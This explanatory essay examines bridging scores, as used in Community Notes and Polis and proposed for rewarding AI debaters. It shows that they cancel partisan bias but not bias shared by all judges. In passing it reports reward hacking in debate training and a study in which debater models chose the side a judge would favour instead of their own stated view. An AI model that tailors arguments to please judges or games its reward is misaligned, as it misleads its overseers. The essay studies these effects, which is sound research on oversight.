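# Why agreement between rival groups cancels partisan bias but not bias that every group shares

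## What does it mean to score an argument by agreement between rival groups?

A cross-group score for an argument, post or comment is high only when people from rival political groups all rate it well. People who write about online platforms also call this approach bridging. Platforms use it to decide which user-written notes and comments to show, and developers could in principle also use it to train AI systems that argue about questions with no checkable answer.

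Suppose two AI systems debate one such question, whether a city should cap rents, with one arguing for the cap and one against. A panel of judges, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, reads the debate and rates how convincing each argument is. Nobody can look up the correct verdict, because it depends partly on forecasts of what builders and landlords would do, and partly on how much a tenant's security should count against an owner's freedom to set a price. The people who run the debate have only the ratings to judge the arguments by. If they train the debaters on those ratings, the debaters will learn to produce whatever raises a rating.

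### What debate is for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses.

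Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would pick it, but the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute to a point simple enough to settle, without weighing every consideration about beaches and weather. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting.

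Debate matters mostly as a way to train models, and in training the judge's verdict is also the reward. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a single model plays both parts. The first player's reward is the fraction r of judge votes that it wins, and the second player's reward is 1 − r. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so the judge is also a model. Reward hacking means earning a high score through flaws in the scoring. The reward formula has no term for truth, so it rewards good arguments only to the extent that the judges vote for them.

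Most tests of debate use questions with known answers so that researchers can count how often the judge is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AI debaters argue over factual claims about COVID-19 in front of 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The judges' accuracy rose by about seven percentage points in each group. These judges resemble those in the rent debate, but every claim had a documented answer, and the researchers did not combine the two groups' verdicts into a score.

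It is unclear how far such results generalize. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they warned against assuming that the result carries over to fuzzier domains. The merits of a rent cap are much fuzzier than a code or logic problem. Irving and colleagues had also thought it easy to doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions, and asked whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments.

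### Why one group's verdict rewards partisan appeals

Suppose only the left-leaning half of the panel votes on the rent cap. The debater for the cap can win votes by attacking landlords as greedy, whether or not that bears on what a cap would do. Its opponent faces the same judges, so it learns to argue that caps hurt poor tenants and to drop every argument from property rights, even the good ones. In the original game the debaters also choose their own answers, so after enough training both might defend the cap. A right-leaning panel would push the debaters in the opposite direction. In both cases, the reward fails to distinguish a sound argument from one that matches what the judges already think.

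Irving and colleagues recognized the general problem, which psychologists call belief bias. People tend to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than by its logic. One remedy they listed was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This is of limited help against partisan bias, because whichever group happens to hold the most seats decides the vote.

Some evidence suggests that models tailor their case to the audience even without training on its verdicts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their own stance on 300 moral and opinion questions, and kept the 145 on which the models' answers stayed consistent when the questions were reworded. They then described to each model a judge with the opposite outlook and let the model choose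 which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had favoured before.

This is evidence that models cater to an audience, but it doesn't show that catering helps them win votes. The researchers had told the judge to stay objective, and the models did better before that judge when they argued for positions they had already endorsed. Judges who really held the described views might well have voted differently, and rewarding models based on those judges' votes would presumably strengthen the tendency to cater.

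Social media platforms face a version of this problem when they order a feed, and Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, contrast two ways to do it. Engagement-based ranking raises a post for a given user if similar users like it, regardless of what dissimilar users think. This puts pressure on writers, and Ovadya and Thorburn mention anecdotal reports that people who write politicians' online messages feel they need inflammatory language to compete. The alternative uses a pattern they call diverse approval, which puts a post that both parties like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom.

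In the rent debate, the same rule changes what a debater should say. An attack on greedy landlords appeals to the left but puts off the right, so it no longer scores well. A proposal to exempt new buildings from the cap, so that current tenants keep their homes and builders still have a reason to build, might do well with both halves of the panel. The remedy is attractive because it gives the debater a motive to look for arguments like the exemption, without anyone having to know the right answer about rent caps or decide which group is more biased.

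### In use for notes and comments, a proposal for debaters

Cross-group scoring is already in everyday use for notes and comments. Polis, an open-source tool used in public consultations on digital policy in Taiwan, groups participants by how they vote and shows each comment's support within every group. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a correction appears publicly if enough raters with different political perspectives agree that it is helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes.

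AI now writes notes in this system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer, built by their own team, wrote 52% of the notes approved for display on X in June 2026. It includes a version of Grok trained further on what people had previously found helpful. So a cross-group score already indirectly shapes what an AI system learns to write.

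Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, had proposed a more direct link, which was to predict how various types of rater would respond to a note, compute the cross-group score from those predictions, and use that score as the reward in training. Debate has a small part in their plan as an aid to the human raters, who would read one AI's attack on a note and another's defense of it before deciding.

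No published study appears to have rewarded debaters with a score for agreement between rival groups. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, observe that existing debate experiments use a single judge per debate. They tested groups of judges, recruited so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. When they pooled the human verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. That is encouraging for panels, but a majority vote doesn't require both groups to agree, the questions had known answers, and the debaters were not trained on the verdicts. The case for or against rewarding agreement between rival groups therefore has to rest on the arithmetic of such scores and on evidence from related systems.

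### What goes into a rating

The first step in the arithmetic is to split each rating into four parts. For example, fans of both clubs at a football match might rate, out of ten, how clearly a tackle in the penalty area deserved a penalty.

Merit (m) is the rating the item would get from a judge free of the distortions under discussion, such as someone with no stake in the match who saw the tackle clearly and at normal speed. Lean (ℓ) is the part of the item's appeal that raises its rating in one group and lowers it in the other. For example, the attacker's fans see a clearer foul than the defender's fans do. Shared bias (b) moves every group's rating in the same direction. If the whole crowd saw the tackle only in a slow-motion replay that made it look more deliberate than it was, both sets of fans would rate it too high. Random error (e) is variation between individual judges that follows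 no pattern, such as when one fan has the sun in her eyes.

The model adds the parts together:

rating = m + b + sℓ + e

The symbol s equals +1 for judges in one group and −1 for judges in the other. For a given argument, m, b and ℓ are the same for every judge, while e varies from judge to judge.

In the rent debate, let s be +1 for left-leaning judges and −1 for right-leaning ones. The debater against the cap tells the story of a family whose landlord stopped repairing their building after a city capped rents. Suppose the story deserves a 4 out of 10 because it concerns only one building, but its grimness adds 2 points to every judge's score. Suppose it also appeals more to the right than to the left, with ℓ = −1. Left-leaning judges then give it 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 on average, and right-leaning judges give it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A left-leaning judge who reads it at the end of a long day might give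 it a 4, in which case e = −1.

Lean, ℓ, includes more than prejudice. A right-leaning judge may rate an argument from property rights highly because of a considered view about property, and the model counts that in ℓ along with team loyalty. A group-specific bias is one whose direction or size differs between the groups, so it may push both groups the same way but push one harder. If a distortion adds 3 points on the left and 1 on the right, the model assigns the average of 2 to b and the remaining difference, 1 point up on the left and 1 down on the right, to ℓ. With two groups, any distortion can be split this way. Real populations divide along more than one line, and a model with two groups ignores the other divisions.

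What b contains in practice is an empirical question, but there are plausible candidates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early anchor, a logical fallacy, jargon or sheer length. Together, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right, although the study was too small to establish the effect of any single device. Judges also found the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. The AI judge in the 2025 experiments on moral questions by Carro and colleagues favoured whoever spoke second, so the direction of such a bias can depend on the judge. Length and speaking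 order have no obvious link to party, but Liu and colleagues did not compare judges by their politics, so their study does not show how far rival groups share these biases.

Rules built on agreement between rival groups remove ℓ, what an argument gains by pleasing one side, and with enough judges they can average out e, the individual accidents. They don't separate b from m, so whatever an argument gains from a bias common to both sides stays in its score and is counted as merit.

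Merit, m, is provisional here because it is whatever remains once someone has decided which influences count as distortions. Merit has a plain meaning for the factual part of the rent question, such as how many flats builders would put up under a cap, because events could eventually show which argument was right. It is less clear that any judge counts as free of distortion on how heavily a tenant's security should weigh against an owner's freedom, and a preference that both groups share might not be a bias at all. A critic who rejects the decision about what counts as a distortion would move part of b back into m.

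## How does requiring agreement remove each side's bias?

If each of two groups has enough judges for their random errors to average out, an argument's average rating is m + b + ℓ in one group and m + b − ℓ in the other. The lean, ℓ, has opposite signs in the two averages, so comparing them shows how much of the argument's appeal is partisan. Cross-group scoring methods differ in how they use this information.

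Suppose for now that there is no shared bias (b = 0) and that judges rate two arguments from the rent debate on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A, for exempting new buildings from the cap, has merit 0.60 and leans slightly to the left (ℓ = 0.05). Argument C, about landlords' profits, has merit 0.50 and leans heavily to the left (ℓ = 0.35). Left-leaning judges rate A at 0.65 and C at 0.85, so a panel of only left-leaning judges picks the worse argument. Right-leaning judges rate A at 0.55 and C at 0.15.

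### Three scores for groups that are already known

The simplest remedy is to average the two groups' ratings. The average of m + b + ℓ and m + b − ℓ is m + b, so the lean ℓ cancels whatever its size.

Another method scores a statement by its lowest group rating, which is m + b − |ℓ|, where |ℓ| is the size of the lean regardless of direction. Remesh, a platform on which large groups answer open questions and vote on each other's answers, scores statements this way. In 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used this score together with the Community Notes method to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both accept (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). At least 84% of participants on every side supported each statement in the final set.

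Polis instead scores a comment by multiplying its approval rates in the different groups, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Bridging*. If we treat each group's approval rate as its average rating, the score for two groups is (m + b + ℓ)(m + b − ℓ), which equals (m + b)² − ℓ².

| Score | Formula | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning judges only | m + b + ℓ | 0.65 | 0.85 |
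| Average of the two groups | m + b | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lowest group | m + b − size of ℓ | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Product of the groups | (m + b)² − ℓ² | 0.36 | 0.13 |

A wins under all three cross-group scores. Averaging cancels lean, so A wins there because its merit is higher. The minimum and the product penalize lean, which is why C falls so far behind under those two scores.

The penalty can rank a better argument below a worse one. Consider an argument with merit 0.70 and lean 0.20, which the left rates at 0.90 and the right at 0.50. It beats A on the average and the product, but its minimum is 0.50, below A's 0.55. A mediator who needs a text that both sides will sign has good reason to prefer A, but the ranking is a mistake if the score is meant to show which argument is sounder.

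Averaging has the opposite weakness of not strictly requiring agreement. An argument that gets 1.00 from one side and 0.20 from the other averages 0.60, the same as A.

### How Community Notes works out who disagrees with whom

X has no list of which raters are on the left. The Community Notes software infers their viewpoints from the ratings alone, using a technique called matrix factorization. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method, which they had built at Twitter for the pilot programme that became Community Notes. It predicts each rating as

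rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and later versions count "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The constant μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is one person's leniency. The two factors describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. The software adjusts the constant, intercepts and factors until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, subject to a penalty on large values.

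The rater factor corresponds to s in the two-group model, except that it can take any value, not just +1 or −1. The note factor corresponds to ℓ, and the note intercept corresponds to m + b, measured from the general level μ. If A and C were notes rated by equally lenient raters from both sides, their intercepts would be about 0.60 − μ and 0.50 − μ, so A would win by the same margin as under the average.

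The penalty on large values stops a note from getting a high intercept from one side's ratings alone. Wojcik and colleagues gave intercepts a penalty weight of 0.15 and factors a weight of 0.03. Suppose ten raters who all have a factor of 1 call a note helpful, and the other terms leave 0.6 of each rating unexplained. A note intercept of 0.6, a note factor of 0.6, or any split between them would account for the remainder. Because the intercept's penalty weight is five times as large, the total penalty is lowest with an intercept of about 0.1 and a factor of about 0.5. Now suppose that five of the ten raters have a factor of −1 instead. A note factor no longer helps, because it would raise the prediction for one half and lower it for the other, so the intercept has to account for nearly all of the 0.6.

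Community Notes displays a note if its intercept reaches 0.40. In this example, only the note with support from both sides reaches it. The current version also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Community Notes therefore cancels a moderate lean, as the average does, and blocks a note with a very large one. After a first pass, the software drops raters who agreed with the provisional outcome less than about two-thirds of the time, then fits the model again.

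The inferred viewpoints are mostly political in practice, although the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted the model to 133 million ratings and compared the result with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries (*Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, 2025). In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor of one sign, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a factor of the opposite sign. In all 13 countries the inferred axis was close to the main political divide, although in Japan and Brazil it also partly reflected hostility to elites.

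### Evidence that the filter works

Twitter's early tests compared matrix factorization with the older rule, a simple vote that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". During the first 45 weeks of the pilot, contributors wrote 15,368 notes and other contributors rated them about 160,000 times. Wojcik and colleagues then showed potentially misleading tweets to Twitter users from outside the programme, and a random subset of these users also saw a note. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the simple vote made people 22% less likely to agree. Republicans rated matrix factorization's selections about ten percentage points more helpful than the vote's, and Democrats about three points more. That is roughly what one would expect if the simple vote had let through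 notes that leaned left.

The 41% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers also used that survey to choose between algorithms. In April 2022 they tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes and found a reduction of about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts the notes were attached to.

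These are good results for a filter meant to find notes that both parties will accept. But accuracy would have to be tested separately, because the survey measured whether notes changed people's minds, and a false note that convinced everyone would have counted as a success.

A team led from the University of California, San Diego, checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, 97% of the notes were accurate, 2% were partly accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% cited poor ones such as blogs. This is encouraging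 on a topic that divides people politically. But we can't tell from these results how much of the accuracy is due to the cross-group rule, because volunteers who write notes about vaccines may simply be careful. To find out, one would have to compare notes that passed the filter with notes that failed it.

*Fact-check?* (2026), a more recent study, partly separates the two stages. It examines 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, the AI model on X, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Part of this gap arises before any filtering, because contributors wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the inaccurate posts and only 10.0% of the accurate ones. The rest arises at the rating stage. Among posts with a critical note, 27.5% of the inaccurate ones ended up with one on display, against 15.5% of the accurate ones. The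 filter therefore favours notes on inaccurate posts by a factor of about 1.8, while the choices of note writers contribute a factor of about 2.5.

Grok's judgments can be wrong. A note displayed on an accurate post also isn't necessarily an error, since 37.4% of such notes dealt with framing, context, outdated information or side details rather than the main claim.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) give more direct evidence that the filter removes partisan lean. They refitted the Community Notes model and tested how well each inferred quantity separates the notes that X displayed from those it labelled "not helpful". The note factor, which records which side a note appeals to, did not help separate them. A randomly chosen displayed note had a higher factor than a randomly chosen rejected one 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither side's notes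 were noticeably more likely to be displayed.

Treating notes equally does not necessarily lead to equal outcomes for the people whose posts receive them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that displayed notes appeared on 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning Americans and 8.3% of those by left-leaning ones. The gap might reflect a difference in the posts' accuracy. It might also be partly an artefact, because the researchers could only study posts that users had not deleted.

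### When the groups are unequal

Averaging cancels the lean only if each group counts equally. Suppose that 70% of the rent panel leans left and an organizer averages over all judges without first averaging within groups. Then 0.4ℓ of the lean is left in the score. C gets 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64 and A gets 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62, so the worse argument scores higher. Computing each group's rating first, as the minimum and the product already do, fixes this. Konya and colleagues expected unequal numbers of Israelis and Palestinians to take part, and chose methods that would give each side the same influence without turning anyone away.

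Giving groups equal weight has a side effect, however, which Blair and colleagues work out for the product of the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group contains 70% of participants and the other 30%, and 60% of all participants approve a comment. If the approval rate is 60% in both groups, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves but only three in seven of the large group do, the total number of approvals is the same, but the product rises to 0.43. For a given number of approvals, Polis can therefore rank a comment that splits the groups above one that doesn't, whereas ranking by the minimum approval rate would put the comment with equal approval in both groups first.

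A larger problem is that unequal groups can change how people rate. In September 2022, Community Notes began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from before and after October 1 of that year. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how they rated a note and how closely its viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

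Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this apparent success as conformity. They think people rated less by party because minority raters had learned to anticipate the majority's verdict. If so, the programme underestimates how far its raters lean, and some of the agreement it finds between the two sides reflects only the majority's view. The before-and-after comparison can't settle this alone, especially because Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same month. But people who had been rating before the change moved further than people who joined after it, which fits the conformity explanation better than a change in who was taking part.

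### When people divide along more than one line

A score can cancel bias only along the divisions it takes into account. Suppose that judges also differ in how far they trust institutions such as health agencies and official statistics, and that this has little to do with left and right. Each rating then contains a second bias, positive for trusting judges and negative for distrustful ones. If 80% of the judges on both political sides are trusting, 0.6 of that bias remains in each group's average. Because both groups share it, it raises the final score as if it were merit, whether the score is the average, the minimum or the product of the two group averages.

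Community Notes uses a single axis, which was reasonable at the start. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis on the small pilot dataset, the error in predicting ratings left out of training fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test in 2026 with 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis clearly improves prediction, while a third adds little. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions.

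They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. This gap doesn't show that the single axis caused it, since the two-axis model also gives the unpublished notes low intercepts, and some of them may simply be less helpful. But the single-axis model doesn't capture that people at one end of the trust axis liked the unpublished notes, and treats these notes as mildly unpopular with everybody.

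Konya and colleagues point out a problem with adding more groups. If statements are scored by their lowest approval rate across many subgroups, such as those defined by age, gender or religiosity, one low rate is enough to rule out a statement that bridges the division people care about, and that rate may be a bad estimate. Blair and colleagues propose averaging instead. For every other comment in the consultation, they divide participants into those who approved it and those who didn't, and score how well the comment in question bridges that split. They then average the scores over all the splits. No single subgroup can then veto a comment, and nobody has to decide in advance which division matters.

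### Controversial topics lose out

Some subjects divide the two sides more than others. Almost anything written about an election will please one side more than the other, whereas both sides dislike fraud. A score that penalizes partisan lean will therefore tend to mark down whole topics, including the good contributions to them.

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested bridging on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also downrank links about controversial topics. They suggest that rankings covering many topics may need to account for the topic of each link.

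Community Notes shows the same pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 12% of notes proposed as corrections were displayed. The figure was 39.0% for American notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, 6.0% for notes about presidential candidates and parties, and 5.5% for notes about Israel and Palestine. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues had foreseen an extreme version of this pattern, in which the system would choose notes well only on trivial topics, though they thought the pilot was doing well on contentious ones.

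This is less of a worry for AI debate as long as developers only compare the scores of arguments about the same question, because the topic is then equally controversial for both debaters. The problem would return if developers compared scores for answers to different questions, for example to choose the best ones for training. A bland remark about potholes could then easily outscore a careful argument about rent caps.

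### When ratings are few

The arithmetic above assumed enough judges on each side, but in the Birdwatch pilot the median note had four ratings. The penalty on intercepts keeps a note's score low until raters with varied viewpoints have endorsed it, so a shortage of ratings mostly keeps good notes off the platform. Andreou and Sirivianos found this in small language communities. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide, but the Greek figure rose to 11.68% when they held the number of ratings per note constant. In the larger set of languages they compared, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate after this adjustment.

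Thin support also makes decisions unstable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) looks at notes that X displayed and later withdrew. When the researchers removed ratings by people with dissimilar viewpoints and ran the selection algorithm again, these notes gained more in estimated helpfulness than any others. The late opposition might have come from people who spotted real faults or from partisans who wanted to remove an inconvenient correction, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

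Real data rarely show how helpful a note truly is, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on simulated raters and notes whose properties they had set. They report a suppression rate, the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and a pollution rate, the share of published notes that are unhelpful. When each of 2,000 raters rated each of 2,000 notes, the cancellation worked as the algebra predicts, with suppression at 1.3% and pollution at 7.0%.

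The results were much worse when ratings were as sparse as on X. Suppression stayed above 40% in every condition with honest raters, and passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. Pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarized. The sparse simulations also used notes that varied more in helpfulness, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference. Results improved when raters mostly judged notes from the opposite side, as one would hope from a method that relies on disagreement.

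One side's bias can also return if its raters block notes they oppose. In the simulations, when about 20% of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes with a particular lean, the algorithm suppressed all of those notes and treated the others much as before. The step that drops unreliable raters missed them because it measures reliability against the consensus, and there were enough of them to shift that consensus.

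These simulations test the filter against every distortion in the Community Notes model, but the model doesn't include a distortion that all raters share on a particular note. The chance that a simulated rater calls a note helpful depends on the general level μ, the rater's leniency, how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and the note's own term, which Truong and colleagues define as its true helpfulness. In this report's notation, that means b = 0 for every note. Their data could not include a note that pleased both sides for a bad reason, so the 1.3% and 7.0% from the best case don't measure how often the algorithm would publish one.

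## Why does a bias held by every side survive?

Shared bias did not affect the ratings of arguments A and C, but it does affect those of argument B, the story of an elderly tenant who died weeks after her landlord doubled the rent and evicted her. One death is weak evidence about what a cap would do across a whole city, so B's merit is only 0.45. B leans slightly to the left (ℓ = 0.05). The story also upsets almost everyone who reads it, whatever their politics, which adds 0.25 to every judge's rating. Left-leaning judges therefore rate B at 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.75, and right-leaning judges rate it at 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.65.

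| Argument | Merit | Left | Right | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exempt new buildings) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| B (the evicted tenant) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| C (landlords' profits) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

B has the least merit of the three and wins under every cross-group score. A panel of only left-leaning judges would have chosen C, which is worse than A but better than B. In this case the cross-group filter produces a worse winner than no filter at all. (A panel of only right-leaning judges would have chosen B too, so the comparison depends on which group would otherwise have decided.)

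This happens because C's partisan appeal outweighed B's emotional appeal among left-leaning judges. The cross-group score removes the partisan appeal but not the emotional appeal.

Cases like this are probably not typical. Suppose that merit, shared bias and lean vary independently and by the same amount across arguments, and that there are enough judges to average out random error. One group's ratings then correlate with merit at 1/√3, or about 0.58, while the average of the two groups' ratings correlates at 1/√2, or about 0.71. So the filter usually helps, but shared bias keeps the correlation well below 1, and adding more judges doesn't raise it further.

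### Ratings alone cannot separate merit from shared bias

No score that uses only the ratings can also remove the shared bias b. Each rating is m + b + sℓ + e, where m is the argument's merit. If m were higher by any amount d and b were lower by the same amount, the sum would stay the same, so every judge would give exactly the same rating. A scoring rule is a function of the ratings, so it would give the argument the same score in both cases, even though its merit would differ.

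Suppose argument B has a merit of 0.45 and a shared bias of 0.25, which makes A the better argument. But suppose the tenant's death does bear on the question, so B has a merit of 0.70 and no shared bias. Then B is better. Every judge gives the same ratings in both cases, so a rule that ranks the arguments by those ratings alone will put the same one first each time and be wrong in one case. A million more judges would only give a more precise estimate of 0.70, the sum of merit and bias. Adding more political groups doesn't help either if they all share the bias.

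A known limit on the size of the shared bias would help. If the bias never exceeded 0.04 in either direction, it could account for at most 0.08 of the difference between two arguments, so B, which leads A by 0.10, would still be ahead without it. But someone would have to establish that limit using evidence other than the ratings.

Judges in a debate often pick a winner instead of rating each argument, and the same problem arises there. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied language models that compare two answers at a time. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers answer 1, shown first, to answer 2 depends on

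θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 if the answer contains extra elaboration and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient c measures how much the judge favours elaboration, and κ measures how much it favours whichever answer comes first. Raising θ for every elaborated answer and lowering c by the same amount leaves the model's prediction for every comparison unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real AI judges and found that the model fitted the data equally well whatever value they gave c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

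The position term κ is an exception. The same two answers can appear in either order, so a judge's preference for whichever comes first will show up in the verdicts. Researchers could measure a general preference for the first or last speaker in a debate by swapping the speaking order. But B's sad story is part of B, so comparing B with other arguments, however often, doesn't show how the judges would have rated B without the story's emotional pull.

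Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers correct for such a bias anyway. They built answers to factual questions from statements they knew to be true or false, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers regardless of quality. AI judges compared the answers to help find the best five of 30. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, counting wins identified only 50% of the best five, and more comparisons didn't help. Treating the padded answers' apparent advantage as bias raised the share to 82%.

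That model worked because it assumed that elaboration was unrelated to quality, which was true by design. The same correction made the rankings worse on two other collections of answers, SummEval and Nectar, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a link between length and quality in those collections. Similarly, an organizer of the rent debate could correct B's score by marking down every argument that tells a sad story, but this would also penalize sad stories that are good evidence.

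Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility has long been known in statistics and psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes through tests. They object that people who evaluate AI systems often report "debiased" scores as if they had measured the bias, when they had assumed its size.

### What if some judges are less biased than others?

The proof above assumed that b is the same for every judge. In practice, a sad story will move some judges more than others. If one set of judges' ratings vary with merit and another set's vary with sadness, perhaps a statistician could remove the bias by finding the two patterns and keeping the one that follows merit.

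Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that judges' scores alone may not be enough to tell which judge to trust, even with unlimited data. In their model, each item has a quality and a nuisance feature, such as length, and each judge gives some weight to both. In the simplest panel, one judge responds only to quality and the other only to length. If quality and length are unrelated across items and follow the same bell curve, each judge's scores follow that curve too, and the two sets of scores are unrelated. The scores would have the same statistical pattern if the judges swapped roles, so they can't be used to tell which judge to trust. The theorem extends this to larger panels whose judges respond to mixtures of the two features.

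The theorem depends on a symmetry between quality and the nuisance feature that real data may lack. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this lack of symmetry. It shows that if the hidden influences on a panel differ in strength, and the judges' patterns of response to them don't overlap, the scores alone are enough to recover those patterns. But the patterns come without labels, so someone still has to decide which one reflects quality. By default, *CARE* picks the influence that causes the most shared variation among the judges, on the grounds that biases are usually weaker or confined to some of the judges.

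This guess is reasonable for many panels of AI judges, but it is least reliable for the kind of bias at issue here. If sadness varied more from argument to argument than merit did, and influenced every judge, the method would select sadness as its measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for doubtful cases. One is to choose the influence spread most evenly across the judges, which wouldn't help against a bias they all share. The other is to use a small set of items with trusted human ratings, which provides information from outside the panel.

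The method's results are mixed, as one would expect if its assumption holds in some cases and not in others. In Shin and Sala's comparison with plain averaging, it reduced the mean error on Yelp reviews from 1.09 to 0.69. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, averaging agreed with people 61.3% of the time, while the two versions of *CARE* agreed 59.4% and 58.1% of the time.

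### Community Notes counts shared bias as helpfulness

The Community Notes model has no separate term for shared bias either. Suppose B were a note that equally lenient raters gave an average of 0.75 on one side and 0.65 on the other. The viewpoint term accounts for each side's 0.05 difference from 0.70, and the other terms account for the 0.70. The general level μ and the raters' leniency also have to fit all the other notes, so they can't rise for B alone. B's intercept therefore includes the shared bias. Ignoring the penalty on large values, it is 0.70 − μ, compared with 0.60 − μ for A.

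The penalty works against notes that only one side likes. But a bias that moves both sides in the same direction is unrelated to viewpoint, so the model attributes it to the note.

The step that drops raters who match the provisional outcome less than two-thirds of the time could even make the bias worse. A rater who isn't swayed by sad stories would correctly mark notes like B "not helpful" when everyone else approves of them. If such notes make up more than about a third of those that count towards her record, the software drops her, and the final scores then depend more on people who have the bias.

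Some descriptions of the note intercept remain correct when there is a shared bias. Wojcik and colleagues define it as the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and Alimohammadi and colleagues call it "perceived overall helpfulness". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) instead calls it "the latent quality of the Note", which is correct only if b = 0.

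Notes about scams illustrate the ambiguity. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud and 12.6% of notes on Ukraine and Russia. They attribute the high rate for scams to raters on both sides recognizing fraudulent claims. That is very likely true of most of these notes. But the ratings would look the same if people on both sides approved of any note that alleged fraud, including notes about honest businesses. Someone would have to investigate the businesses to find out which explanation is right.

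### A bias that affects every argument equally

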